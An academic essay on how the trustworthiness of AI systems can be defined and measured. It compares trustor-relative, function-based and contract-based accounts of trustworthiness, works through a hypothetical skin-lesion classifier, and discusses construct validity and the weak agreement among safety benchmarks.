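# Measuring the trustworthiness of AI systems: facets that are only partly observed and how they are combined

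## What is being measured: trustworthiness, its facets and its signs

The trustworthiness of an AI system is the degree to which it meets the standards of whoever must decide whether to rely on it. A hospital faces that decision when it buys diagnostic software, and so does a patient who uses a phone app to check a mole. Neither can observe trustworthiness directly, but they have signs of it, such as an accuracy figure in the manual, a certificate, colleagues' opinions and perhaps a few weeks of their own experience. Measuring trustworthiness means judging the system from such signs. The word itself needs clarifying first, because researchers have used it for more than one thing.

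### Trust, reliance and two senses of trustworthiness

The *trustor* is the person or body that must decide whether to rely on a system. The term comes from research on people at work. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other party will do something that matters to the trustor, whether or not the trustor can monitor that party. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), applied the idea to machines and defined trust as an attitude in which the trustor expects help in reaching a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the trustor has something to lose. A willingness is perhaps closer to an intention than to an attitude, but both definitions make trust a state of the trustor's mind.

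Lee and See distinguish reliance, which is behaviour, from trust because the two often diverge. An operator may trust an automatic controller but not use it, because there is no time to switch it on or because doing so takes more effort than it saves. People also act as if they trust when they do not. Mayer and colleagues describe an employee who cooperates with a coworker he distrusts because a powerful manager would punish any betrayal. Records of how often people use a system are therefore weak evidence of whether they trust it, and even weaker evidence of whether they should trust it.

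Lee and See mention the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. They also mention paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit. We can say that the crew trusted too much and the mill operators too little only by comparing their trust with what the machines could actually do.

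Some scholars use "trustworthiness" to mean an attribute of the trusted party, while others mean the trustor's perception of it, as *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025) notes in a review of 43 papers from two AI ethics conferences. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025) calls the first *actual trustworthiness* and defines it as how far a system meets a trustor's standards for a given task at a given time. It calls the trustor's own estimate of this *perceived trustworthiness*. The paper reports no experiment, but proposes a conceptual model, the Trustworthiness Assessment Model, of how a trustor forms this estimate of a system's actual trustworthiness.

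Questionnaires can mix trust with perceived trustworthiness. Schlicker and colleagues point to a widely used scale of trust in automation, published by Jian and colleagues in 2000, which contains the statements "The system has integrity", "I can trust the system" and "I am familiar with the system". The first concerns perceived trustworthiness and the second concerns trust. The third seems to concern neither, since a person can trust a completely unfamiliar system. Even a questionnaire that separated these would measure only people's perceptions, so a thousand people agreeing that a diagnostic program has integrity would not establish that it does.

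### Facets, and the trouble with listing them

Almost all writers on trustworthiness divide it into components, here called *facets*. Mayer and colleagues found that earlier authors had named anywhere from one to ten characteristics, and reduced these to ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill in a specific domain, so a company may rightly trust an analyst with its technical work but not with its most important customer. Benevolence is the wish to do the trustor good for reasons other than profit. Integrity is adherence to principles that the trustor finds acceptable, so someone who is consistently selfish does not have it.

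Ability, benevolence and integrity can vary independently. Mayer and colleagues imagine an employee looking for a mentor. If a mentor has great ability and known integrity but no attachment to the employee, the employee would be unwise to confess mistakes to him. A well-meaning mentor without ability may do real damage to the employee's career. A lack of any of the three can thus undermine trust, but each comes in degrees, and Mayer and colleagues leave open how low one can fall before trust is lost.

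Ability applies easily to software, but it is much less clear what benevolence would mean for automation. Lee and See, building on earlier work by Lee and Moray, instead use performance, process and purpose. Performance replaces ability and concerns what the automation does, that is, its reliability and record. Process replaces integrity and concerns how the automation works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose replaces benevolence and concerns why the designers built the automation and whether people use it as the designers intended. This last substitution is the strained one because any goodwill now belongs to the designers, so a trustor who wants to judge it has to consider them rather than the machine.

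Official lists are longer. In January 2023 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a voluntary guide, the *AI Risk Management Framework*. Its chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) lists seven characteristics of trustworthy systems:

- validity and reliability
- safety
- security, along with resilience when something unexpected happens
- accountability and transparency
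- explainability (how the system reaches an output) and interpretability (what the output means to the user)
- protection of privacy
- fairness, which includes keeping harmful bias in check

NIST treats validity and reliability as a necessary condition of trustworthiness and the base for the other characteristics. It leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgement. On 9 December 2026, NIST released for comment a draft successor to its AI Risk Management Framework, titled SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, with "SI" (super intelligence) replacing "AI" (NIST, 2026).

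Where fairness belongs among the facets of trustworthiness depends on which list is used. Mayer and colleagues, who absorb an older list of ten factors into their own three, put it under integrity. Liao and Sundar (2022), in *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, put it under ability, because they mean by it the absence of performance gaps between demographic groups. NIST lists it separately. Part of the disagreement is about the word, since fairness in a manager is not quite the same quality as equal error rates in a classifier. Transparency is also hard to place. NIST counts it among the characteristics of a trustworthy system, while Liao and Sundar regard it as a way for users to find out about the other characteristics, and what users find may be unfavorable. NIST acknowledges that a transparent system need not be accurate or fair.

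It seems best to treat any list of facets as one reasonable way to divide the subject. The division may also reflect what researchers know how to test. Mehrotra and colleagues found that the papers they reviewed concentrated on technical attributes and covered the social setting in which people use the systems much less. Schlicker and colleagues use ability, benevolence and integrity as example facets but do not tie their model to one list. They also allow facets to have subfacets, such as accuracy under ability.

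### Latent constructs

Whichever list one uses, nobody can observe the facets directly. Psychologists have long studied such properties, which they call *latent constructs* and infer from things they can observe. Cognitive ability is a familiar example. Psychologists define it, revise the definition, write tests that they hope will draw on it, and infer a person's ability from the answers. A bad night's sleep can lower the score without changing the ability. No better instrument gives the true value, so psychologists can't check a test as one checks a kitchen scale against a standard weight. The tests are still more or less reliable, and schools and employers use them.

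People make such inferences about each other without any tests. Schlicker and colleagues give the example of an observer who takes someone to be extraverted because they wear colourful clothes and talk a lot. Psychologists have models of how observers do this and what makes them right or wrong, and Schlicker and colleagues apply these models to people judging machines.

The comparison with cognitive ability is imperfect because actual trustworthiness, as defined above, depends on the standards of a particular trustor, whereas a person's cognitive ability is the same whoever asks about it. Psychologists also commonly suppose that cognitive ability produces a person's test answers, but it is far from obvious that a single property of an AI system produces both its accuracy and its fairness. Calling trustworthiness "latent" leaves open the question of whether its facets share an underlying property.

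### The requirement list

Schlicker and colleagues explain their model with a requirement list. The entries on the list are the trustor's *standards*, such as accuracy of at least 90% or no sharing of personal data, and each has a box beside it. They set these standards against the *system characteristics*, which are all the facts about the system that hold regardless of who is asking. These include how it performs on a given set of data, what data its developers trained it on, which company is behind it and what the interface looks like. Many of these facts are available only in theory.

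A perfect assessor, who knows every characteristic of a system, could mark each standard on a trustor's list as met or failed. The completed list would represent the system's actual trustworthiness for that trustor. The trustor fills in the same list as well as possible, and the result is perceived trustworthiness. When the trustor cannot tell whether the system meets a standard, that standard stays unmarked. Someone who knows nothing about the system leaves every standard unmarked, and in most cases some are still unmarked when the assessment is over.

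Because actual trustworthiness is a match between two things, it can change from either side. A virus mutates, and a program that recognises viruses becomes less accurate although nobody has touched the program. Or the standard differs. Schlicker and colleagues imagine two users of a diagnostic system who both ask whether it will do better than they would themselves. A novice may be content with 85% accuracy, while an expert wants 95%. A system that is right 90% of the time gets a tick from the novice and a cross from the expert, and neither has made a mistake. (Whether every trustor's standard deserves equal respect is a further dispute.)

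The other medical example keeps the standard fixed and varies the patient. A classifier examines skin lesions for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. It is right 95% of the time on light skin and 80% of the time on dark skin. Two trustors, one with light skin and one with dark skin, both require 90% accuracy. The classifier meets this standard for the first trustor but not for the second. These figures are hypothetical, but in a clinic nobody would be told the true accuracies, and this makes the case difficult.

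### Cues

The trustors in a clinic have *cues*, where a cue is any observable sign from which a trustor infers a facet. Schlicker and colleagues count accuracy metrics in a manual, an explanation of an output, a crash, the look of the interface, a company logo, and a "trustworthy AI" label as cues. Another assessor's verdict is also a cue, and that assessor's own standards will have shaped it.

Even the most respectable cue is distinct from the facet. Liao and Sundar separate a model's real performance, which is an attribute of the model, from a performance metric, which somebody calculates on test data in order to approximate that attribute. The skin-lesion classifier shows how far apart they can be. Suppose that the manual gives a single accuracy figure from a test on 1,000 images, 900 of light skin and 100 of dark. At the stipulated rates the classifier gets 855 of the light-skin images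 right and 80 of the others, 935 in all, and the manual reports 93.5%. More generally, if a share *d* of the test images shows dark skin, the overall accuracy in per cent is

95 − 15*d*,

which stays above 90 as long as *d* is less than one third. A manufacturer could test honestly, report honestly, and still lead the dark-skinned patient to tick a box that deserves a cross.

Schlicker and colleagues name four things that an accurate assessment depends on, two of which concern the system. A cue must be *relevant*, meaning that it correlates closely with the facet being assessed. Task performance is a relevant cue, much more so than brand popularity. A humanlike interface tends to raise people's trust, but it may be unrelated to what a system can do, since a designer can give one to any system. The cue must also be *available*. The classifier's manufacturer, for example, may have separate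 figures for light and dark skin but never publish them.

The remaining two conditions concern the trustor. *Detection* fails when the separate figures are public but sit behind a faint link that nobody clicks. *Utilisation* means reading the cue correctly and giving it the right weight. Schlicker and colleagues cite experiments on utilisation which suggest that lay people give more weight to a handful of their own experiences with a system than to the results of large-scale testing, and more weight to early errors than to later ones. The trustor's standards also affect the search for cues. For example, a trustor who cares about privacy may read the terms and conditions.

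A failure at any of the four points can spoil the assessment, and the remedies differ. Training patients to read accuracy tables doesn't help if no table covers their skin. For the same reason, Schlicker and colleagues distinguish an *accurate* assessment, which matches actual trustworthiness, from a *justified* one, which makes appropriate use of the cues available to the trustor. An assessment can be justified but wrong. The patient who saw 93.5% and ticked the box may be an example, depending on what the patient knew. A patient who knew that such classifiers can do worse on dark skin should have left the box empty, because the overall figure doesn't show how accurate the classifier is on dark skin. The model is vague about how much a trustor ought to know before an assessment counts as justified.

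### Why any judgement of trustworthiness is an inference

From these materials Schlicker and colleagues draw a conclusion on which most of the problems of measurement depend. They state it in little more than a sentence and soften it with a "typically". Set out in steps, the argument seems to be this:

1. A system's actual trustworthiness consists of several facets.
2. Trustors know each facet only through cues.
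3. The cues draw on only part of the relevant data.
4. Nobody knows exactly how the facets combine into actual trustworthiness.
5. Therefore any overall judgement of a system's trustworthiness is an inference, and it has two separate sources of error: the estimates of the facets and the way of combining them.

The argument does not establish how large the errors in such judgements are, so it does not show that the judgements are worthless. Similarly, the nature of cognitive ability does not imply that examinations are worthless. Each premise still deserves a closer look.

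Mayer and colleagues, Lee and See, and NIST all agree that trustworthiness has several facets, but this might not hold for a particular trustor. Someone who required only accuracy would still have to find out how accurate the system is, but would have no facets to combine. This raises the questions of whose requirements count and whether the several facets are ultimately a single property.

The claim that trustors know facets only through cues seems to conflict with the fact that anyone can count how many test images the classifier gets right. Schlicker and colleagues are not entirely consistent here, since they list accuracy on a particular data set among the system characteristics but say elsewhere that nobody can measure accuracy directly. The distinction in Liao and Sundar removes most of the difficulty. The count is an exact fact about those images, but the trustor wants to know how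 accurate the classifier will be for future patients, and the count is a cue to that. It is therefore fair to ask whether a given test measures the facet it is named after.

Incomplete data are a separate difficulty. Even with a suitable test, an evaluator may have too few cases, or many cases that all lack the same information. If no one recorded skin tone, another million images of the same kind would not reveal the gap between 95% and 80%. Having too few cases mainly makes it harder to estimate performance, while missing information particularly harms judgements of fairness. Evaluators with limited access to a system may face both problems.

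The premise that nobody knows how the facets combine is the hardest to pin down, because it could mean two things. There may be a correct way of combining them that no one has discovered, or there may be nothing to discover until the trustor decides what matters most. Schlicker and colleagues write of *accurately assessing* how the facets combine, which suggests an undiscovered fact. But they define actual trustworthiness relative to a trustor's standards, so the importance of each standard would seem to be for the trustor to settle too. Their list of requirements has no weights, and they say that actual trustworthiness is a function of which requirements are met without saying which function. They do call the combining of cues an empirical question, but there they are discussing how people form perceptions, a psychological question whose answer would not show how anyone ought to combine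 the facets. On either reading, an evaluator has to adopt some rule for combining them, and the model does not supply one.

The classifier shows that the two sources of error are separate, if its accuracy on each skin type is treated as a component to combine. Suppose one evaluator knows both true accuracies. If she weights them by a clinic's patients, one in ten of whom has dark skin, she gets 93.5% and the classifier passes. If she takes a plain average, she gets 87.5% and it fails. It also fails if she requires 90% for each group. The verdict depends on the rule even though she knows the components exactly. Now suppose a second evaluator has settled on requiring 90% for each group but can find only 20 images of dark skin. A classifier whose true accuracy on dark skin is 80% will get 18 or more of the 20 right about one time in five, and he will then pass it. More images would make this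 mistake less likely, but they wouldn't help the first evaluator choose a rule.

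## By whose standard a system counts as trustworthy

An evaluator who knew the skin-lesion classifier's true accuracies, 95% on light skin and 80% on dark skin, might still be unable to say how trustworthy it is, because she would not know whose requirements to apply. Two evaluators who disagree about the classifier can both be right if trustworthiness depends on who is asking, but not if it has one true value, as cognitive ability does. The main accounts of trustworthiness differ on whether it has one true value, and therefore on what a measurement should approximate.

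### Standards that come from the trustor

Schlicker and colleagues hold that a system has a separate actual trustworthiness for each trustor, and they therefore call actual trustworthiness subjective. The word is slightly misleading, because a trustor may choose her standard but can still be wrong about whether the system meets it.

In the example of the novice and the expert, the novice requires 85% accuracy and the expert 95%, because each compares the system with their own skill. A system with 90% accuracy is therefore good enough for the novice but not for the expert, even though its accuracy is not a matter of opinion.

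The skin-lesion classifier supports the relative account less than it first seems to. Its two patients share a standard of 90%, but the classifier performs better on one patient's skin than on the other's. We can describe this without mentioning trustors: the classifier does one task well and a neighbouring task less well. Any account that specifies what a system is trustworthy *to do* can accommodate that. The case of the novice and the expert is harder for a rival account to explain, because they give the same system the same task.

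Schlicker and colleagues argue that standards are not arbitrary, because people take them from their goals, their culture, the law and public debate about AI. Trustors in different positions can still have very different standards. A developer may want a system to beat the best existing one on a benchmark, while the managers who buy it want lower costs, and a European certifier might reject a system that an American certifier would accept. Knowles, Richards and Kroeger (2022), in *The Many Facets of Trust in AI*, distinguish users, who knowingly work with a system, from subjects, whom it affects whether or not they chose it, and from controllers, who develop, buy, audit or regulate it. The same patient can be a user when she opens a phone app and a subject when a hospital runs the classifier on her photographs. Controllers apply formal criteria, which may not match what users and subjects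 look for.

### Standards that come from the system's function

Other philosophers find the standard in the system itself. In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, Simion and Kelp (2023) define trustworthiness as a disposition to fulfil one's obligations. They argue that a machine has obligations in roughly the sense that a heart ought to pump blood, because each has a function and so there is a way it ought to work.

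On this account, a thing can have two kinds of function. Its *design function* is what its designers intended it to do. Its *etiological function* is something useful that earlier things of the same type did, which helps explain why the type still exists. Cutting is a knife's function in both senses. When the two conflict, Simion and Kelp let the etiological function override the design function. Their example is a cancer-diagnosis program that cannot recognise the simplest common tumours because of a flaw in its design. It does everything in its design plan, yet it is less trustworthy than an ordinary program, because such programs exist to recognise tumours.

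The account also answers Simion and Kelp's complaint that a list of facets can be correct without explaining why those facets belong on it. If trustworthiness is a matter of obligations, a facet belongs on the list for a system when the system's function requires it. A credit-scoring program should be explainable because a rejected applicant needs to know how to improve her score, but a diagnostic program may not need to be explainable to patients, who could not follow the explanation.

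Simion and Kelp can explain the disagreement between the novice and the expert by separating the *degree* to which a system is trustworthy from the *threshold* for calling it so. The degree depends on how strongly the system is disposed to do what it ought to do, while the threshold depends on the conversation. The novice who says "this system is trustworthy" and the expert who denies it may both be right, even though the system's degree of trustworthiness hasn't changed. People disagree in much the same way about who is tall. Some relativity remains, because which of the system's obligations are relevant also depends on the conversation, and patients may have different ones in mind from the people who finance the hospital.

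A more serious difficulty is that a system's function may be bad for the person deciding whether to rely on it. The philosopher J. Adam Carter raised the case of YouTube's recommender system, whose function is to keep people watching. It could do this perfectly and still spread conspiracy theories. Kelp and Simion (2024), in *Trustworthy AI*, reply that such a system is trustworthy when it comes to keeping people watching but not preventing conspiracy theories. They compare it to a trustworthy gang member who promptly carries out the killings his boss orders. They say moral norms bear on whether we should use the recommender, not on how trustworthy it is.

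The reply is consistent, but it leaves out much of what people want to know when they ask whether a system is trustworthy. A parent who asks this about a recommender does not want to know whether it will keep her son watching. The skin-lesion classifier raises a related problem, because its function might be to recognise melanoma in patients generally or to recognise it equally well on every skin type. If such classifiers continue to exist because they do well on average, their history may give no reason to require that they treat the two groups equally. An evaluator would have to decide how specifically to describe the function before measuring anything, and it is not obvious that the history settles this.

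### Standards that someone has written down

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) defines trustworthiness relative to a contract, which avoids the need to identify a function. A contract here is any behaviour that people expect of a model, such as accuracy, privacy or equal treatment of racial groups. A model is trustworthy *to* a contract if it can maintain that contract. People may trust a model based on an unspoken contract, but Jacovi and colleagues insist that anyone who discusses that trust should make the contract explicit.

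They show why with the example of a model that chooses between two answers and is right half the time. It seems clear that nobody should trust it to be right in general. But if an explanation of its behaviour shows that it does better on some kinds of case than on others, a user can tell when to believe it, even though its overall accuracy has not changed. A loan officer might learn, for instance, that a credit-scoring model is right more often about certain groups of applicants. The model may then meet a contract to be right about those applicants, even though it fails a contract to be right in general.

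The same approach applies to the skin-lesion classifier. In a clinic where one patient in ten has dark skin, it is right for 93.5% of patients, so it meets a contract that requires at least 90% accuracy overall. It does not meet a contract that requires at least 90% accuracy on each skin type. These findings do not conflict, because they apply to different contracts.

Simion and Kelp criticise accounts of this kind, particularly that of the philosopher Katherine Hawley, on whose work Jacovi and colleagues draw. For Hawley, being trustworthy means avoiding unfulfilled commitments. A self-driving car that never agreed to drive anyone anywhere would then count as trustworthy, because it would have no commitments to break. If a machine's commitments come from its design, the program that misses common tumours also fulfils all of its commitments. The objection is strongest where the designer sets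 the terms. Jacovi and colleagues suggest taking contracts from the European Commission's guidelines for trustworthy AI, which gives the designer less freedom, but their definition still allows undemanding contracts. If a manufacturer promises 60% accuracy and delivers 80%, the system is trustworthy to that contract, and the buyer must judge whether the promised accuracy is good enough.

Ferrario (2025), in *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, gathers a system's contracts into a *trustworthiness profile* and adds a numerical level for how well the system keeps them. In his toy example, the only contract concerns accuracy. The level is 1 if accuracy is at least 90%, 0.5 if it is lower but at least 70%, and 0 otherwise. By this rule, the skin-lesion classifier has level 1 on light skin and 0.5 on dark skin. Some trustors care about differences in accuracy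 that do not change the level. For example, the expert who needs 95% cannot use the level to choose between systems with 90% and 99% accuracy, because both have level 1.

Ferrario wants coarse levels because he uses them to decide whether a system is still the same system after an update, and a tiny drop in accuracy should not make it a different one. In his account, the contracts reflect the norms of a *social system*, such as a company, a research group or an international body. This makes trustworthiness relative to a community's requirements, though not to each user's.

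European law already works somewhat like this, if Ferrario's reading in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) is correct. Under the EU AI Act, an assessment before a high-risk system goes on sale sets a baseline of its intended purpose and the requirements for working properly. Providers then monitor the system against this baseline, and a substantial modification calls for a new assessment. Such a scheme would have to resolve disputes like one Ferrario describes, in which a vendor offers airports two equally accurate face-recognition systems and charges much more for the faster one. The officials reply that the speed makes little difference because passengers have to queue anyway. Whether the faster system deserves a higher score depends on whether speed is one of the commitments, which someone has to decide before anything is measured.

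### Reliable but not trustworthy

All these accounts assume that a machine can be trustworthy, which Ryan (2020) denies in *In AI We Trust*. He argues that something must be capable of being trusted to be worthy of trust, and he tests AI against three accounts of trust. On the *rational* account, trusting someone means predicting that they will do what we are counting on, whatever their motives. The *affective* account adds that we expect them to act out of goodwill towards us, and the *normative* account adds that we expect them to act as they should. With either addition, a failure can be a betrayal as well as a disappointment. AI meets the rational account's requirements, but Ryan regards that as mere reliance. In his view, AI fails the affective account because it has no feelings and so cannot have goodwill, and it fails the normative account because nobody can hold it responsible for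 what it does. He also fears that calling machines trustworthy draws responsibility away from the people who develop and use them.

Al, in *(E)-Trust and Its Function*, also opposes applying trust to AI but concedes that this line of argument is open to counterarguments, since some people do experience trust in AI systems, and we trust animals and institutions, which are not human either. Kelp and Simion reply more directly, using Hawley's example of a colleague who brings extra sandwiches to work every day. You may predict that he will bring them tomorrow and be disappointed if he doesn't, but you have no right to feel betrayed, because he never owed you a sandwich. On this reading, trust differs from reliance in that it involves an expectation about what someone *ought* to do. We can have such expectations of a diagnostic program, since its function determines how it ought to work.

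This shows that something lies between bare prediction and goodwill, but it does not fully answer Ryan. When a program misses a tumour, the patient complains to the hospital or the manufacturer, and it would be odd to complain to the program. In *Beyond the algorithm*, Song, Savulescu and Dunn (2026) try to accommodate both views by ascribing trustworthiness to a whole network: the technology, its developers, the professionals who use it and the surrounding legal and social institutions. Those who think trust requires goodwill can then look for it in the people and require only that the software be reliable.

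The dispute makes a practical difference to measurement only for facets such as integrity and benevolence. Someone who accepts Ryan's argument still needs to know how often the classifier is right. But they will look for integrity and benevolence in the company rather than in the software, so a test of the software alone will leave those facets out.

### The trustor who lowers her standard

The patient with dark skin requires 90% accuracy, and the classifier is right 80% of the time on skin like hers. Suppose she gets tired of looking for a better one and decides that 75% is enough. On the relative account, the classifier is now more trustworthy for her, even though it will make as many mistakes as before.

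Schlicker and colleagues accept this consequence, which follows from defining actual trustworthiness as a match that can improve through a change on either side. They add that lowering a standard may be useful when a trustor has unrealistic expectations, for instance that machines perform almost perfectly. A patient who demanded 100% accuracy would have to reject every classifier and every dermatologist. It is also hard to reject the consequence while accepting that a system can become less trustworthy when a standard rises. If the novice becomes so skilled that she now needs 95% accuracy, few people would object to saying that a system with 90% accuracy is no longer good enough for her.

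Critics would answer that the patient's decision has changed nothing about the classifier. In Simion and Kelp's terms, she has lowered the threshold for calling it trustworthy, but its degree of trustworthiness is the same. For Jacovi and colleagues, there are two contracts, one at 90% that the classifier fails to meet and one at 75% that it meets. On Ferrario's account, a system with a different profile counts as a different system, so rewriting the official contract from 90% to 75% would replace the old classifier with a new one. It is hard to believe that editing a document could do this to software. Still, the account has some merit as a rule for keeping records, because it stops anyone from lowering the standard and presenting the result as an improvement.

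The best reason to resist the relative account is probably that it would let a manufacturer make a system more trustworthy by using advertising to lower expectations, which may cost less than collecting more images of dark skin. Mehrotra and colleagues conclude from their review that trustworthiness is a contested concept shaped by those with the power to define it, but patients seldom have that power.

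An obvious remedy is to separate the claim that a system meets the trustor's own standard from the claim that it meets a justified one. This deals with the easy cases. The patient who gives up demanding perfection replaces an unjustified standard with a justified one, which the system may have met all along. The patient whom advertising has worn down replaces a justified standard with an unjustified one. In both cases the system comes closer to meeting the trustor's own standard, but how well it meets a justified standard does not change.

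Restricting the relative account to justified standards is an incomplete remedy, because it needs some account of what justifies a standard. Schlicker and colleagues explain where standards come from, but not what justifies them. A system's function supplies a standard, but it may be the wrong one for the user, as with the recommender system, and a contract may set too low a standard. The novice and the expert also both seem justified in their different standards. The restriction therefore excludes standards based on whims, but whether a system counts as trustworthy still depends on whose justified standard is used.

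Suppose the patient lives far from any dermatologist, and the only doctor nearby is right about lesions like hers 70% of the time. The novice's test is whether the system does better than the alternative. By that test, 75% is a sensible standard, and she has good reason to use the classifier. She also has good reason to complain that it serves light-skinned patients better, and the lack of a dermatologist doesn't weaken that complaint. The same standard can be justified for deciding whether she should rely on the system and still be too low for judging what its makers owe her. Anyone who calls a standard justified needs to say which of these purposes they mean.

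### What an evaluator would have to report

If Simion and Kelp are right, a system has one correct trustworthiness value for each task it has the function of doing. Two evaluators who arrive at different values disagree about a fact, and better evidence could in principle settle the disagreement. Only the final verdict, "trustworthy" or "not trustworthy", depends on a threshold set from outside. Ryan would call this value reliability and ask for a separate judgement of the people responsible.

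On the relative account, a system has one trustworthiness value per trustor. A manufacturer cannot publish a score for every patient, but it can publish the accuracies of 95% and 80% separately and let each patient apply her own standard. A general "trustworthy AI" label is much less useful. Schlicker and colleagues warn that people who see one may assume the system meets their own standards and not investigate further.

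The contract account yields one value per stated contract. A certificate would have to specify the contract, for example "at least 90% accuracy on each skin type", and a system could hold one certificate and fail to obtain another without contradiction. This seems the most workable form of report, because an evaluator can also write down what the other accounts require, a trustor's standard or the demands of a function, as a contract. The account does not settle which contracts are worth having. The evaluator also still needs a suitable test, which Jacovi and colleagues describe as one that a system can pass only if it can keep the contract.

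## Whether a test measures the facet it is named after

Suppose a hospital wants an AI assistant that does not stereotype patients, and a vendor reports that its assistant scored 95% on a bias test. The hospital can compare that score with its written requirement, but the comparison is useful only if the test measures bias, which its title does not guarantee. Social scientists have the same problem with traits they cannot observe directly, such as cognitive ability, and have developed ways to check what a test measures.

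### Constructs and errors

Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, apply these methods to computer systems. They distinguish a construct from its *operationalisation*, the procedure that yields a number for it. A measurement model states the assumptions that link the two. For example, measuring socioeconomic status by income assumes that income can stand in for wealth, education and occupation, so a wealthy artist with a low income will get too low a score. They argue that people who build software often treat the operationalisation as if it were the construct, and so do not notice when the two differ.

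Even measuring height requires assumptions. Someone has to decide whether hair and shoes count, and for a person who uses a wheelchair, sitting height may matter more than standing height. After making these decisions, we can write the *n*th measurement of a person's height as

ĥₙ = h + εₙ,

where h is the true height and εₙ is the error. If the errors are zero on average, the mean of many measurements approaches h.

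Some errors do not average out. Jacobs and Wallach cite a study of dating websites in which both men and women overstated their height, but men did so more often and by more. Averaging thousands of profiles would not remove these errors, and the averages would exaggerate the height difference between men and women. Similarly, the single figure of 93.5% in the skin-lesion classifier's manual is 1.5 points too low for light skin and 13.5 points too high for dark skin, however many images the manufacturer tests.

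### Reliability and the kinds of validity

A measurement is *reliable* if repeating it gives similar results while the construct stays the same. Jacobs and Wallach mention Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with over 26 years of experience. A statistical model of teacher effectiveness gave him 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching is unlikely to have improved that much. With software, an evaluator also has to check that nobody updated the system between tests.

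A reliable procedure can still give the same wrong answer every time. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a score measures the property it is said to measure. Jacobs and Wallach divide it into several kinds, most of which are illustrated by their example of software that American hospitals used to choose patients for programmes of extra care. The software measured patients' need for care by the expected cost of that care.

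A measure has *content validity* if it covers the whole construct and nothing else. Cost lacks it as a measure of illness because it also depends on access to care. A measure has *discriminant validity* if its scores do not partly measure some other construct. Only 18% of the patients the software selected were Black, although Black Americans have worse health on average, because equally sick Black patients had less access to care and so cost less. A measure has *predictive validity* if its scores predict other things that the construct should predict. Black and white patients with the same expected costs differed in health. *Consequential validity* concerns the effects of using the scores. In this case, the software made existing health inequalities worse.

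A test has *convergent validity* if its scores agree with other measures of the same construct. Those measures must already have been validated, or the agreement may mean little. For instance, different scores for a defendant's risk of reoffending may agree because they all rely on arrest records, which include false arrests and leave out crimes that led to no arrest.

A test can also lose validity when it is used on a new population. A test has *measurement invariance* if subjects with the same true level of the construct have the same distribution of scores, whatever their group. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue against assuming invariance when giving language models personality or intelligence tests designed for people. They compare the practice to reading a robot arm's pulse with a heart-rate monitor.

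A meaningless score on a personality questionnaire can look reasonable. Some statements are scored in reverse, so agreeing with "I am careful" raises a score and agreeing with "I am careless" lowers it. If a model answers 4 on a five-point scale to every statement, it scores 4 on the regular statements and 2 on the reversed ones, for an average of 3 if there are equally many of each. In one reference sample that Sühr and colleagues cite, human averages ranged from 2.89 to 3.66, so an evaluator might conclude that the model has an ordinary human personality.

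### Whether tests with the same name agree

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. For *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) collected results for 53 language models on 56 benchmarks. They asked whether benchmarks meant to measure the same property agree, and whether they agree more than benchmarks meant to measure different properties. Researchers normally compare a new test with a validated one, but few if any AI benchmarks have been validated, so Desai and colleagues compared all the benchmarks with one another.

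The researchers first had to decide which benchmarks were meant to measure the same thing. For each benchmark, they took a short phrase describing its intended target from the paper that introduced it. They used the categories of HELM, an earlier benchmarking project, where these existed, and grouped the rest themselves. For example, they put a test of "safety discrimination capabilities" and a "content safety dataset" together under *safety detection*. In total, they grouped 17 benchmarks under four capability concepts (reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarisation) and 39 under seven safety concepts (refusal of harmful requests, over-refusal of harmless ones, safety detection, ethics, privacy, unsafe behaviour and bias). The labels are broad, so the developers of two benchmarks with the same label may have intended to measure rather different things.

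Desai and colleagues dropped eight benchmarks before the main analysis. On four, the best model scored little better than the median model, so the rankings meant little. On the other four, scores depended on whether models gave their answers in the expected format. For instance, the prompt for the question-answering test bAbI asked for a single word, but 52 of the 1,000 items required a two-step route, such as "west north". 47 of the models scored zero on those items.

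They calculated a rank correlation for each pair of the remaining 48 benchmarks. This is 1 if both benchmarks put the models in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. Capability benchmarks with the same label agreed fairly consistently, but safety benchmarks often did not. For refusal, safety detection and bias, many correlations were close to zero or negative. The average correlation between benchmarks with the same label was 0.29 higher for capabilities than for safety. A hospital that chose its assistant using one bias benchmark might therefore have chosen a different assistant if it had used another.

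Rankings discard most of the data, so Desai and colleagues also examined individual answers on 37 benchmarks whose items have a simple right-or-wrong score. They used a standard formula from educational testing, in which the probability that model *m* gets item *i* right is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θₘ − bᵢ))),

where θₘ is the model's level of some trait and bᵢ is the difficulty of the item. For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted the formula once with a single θ per model and once with a separate θ for each benchmark. They then predicted the 20% of answers that they had held back. If both benchmarks measure the same trait, separate values of θ should hardly improve the predictions.

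They measured the improvement by AUC, the probability that the formula gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher prediction than a randomly chosen wrong one. Separate values raised AUC by 0.012 for capability benchmarks with the same label and by 0.032 for safety benchmarks. This agrees with the rankings, but both gains are small, and the method assumes that each benchmark measures a single trait.

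The safety benchmarks may be sound even though they agree only weakly. Desai and colleagues say that safety concepts may have many sides and may depend on the task, the user and the norms that apply. They mention the Apgar score, which doctors give to newborns by adding up five signs that need not correlate. A test of heart rate and a test of muscle tone could rank babies quite differently and both be sound. Similarly, a benchmark about job applications and one about stereotypes in stories could each measure a part of bias, and it would then be a mistake to report either as a measure of bias in general.

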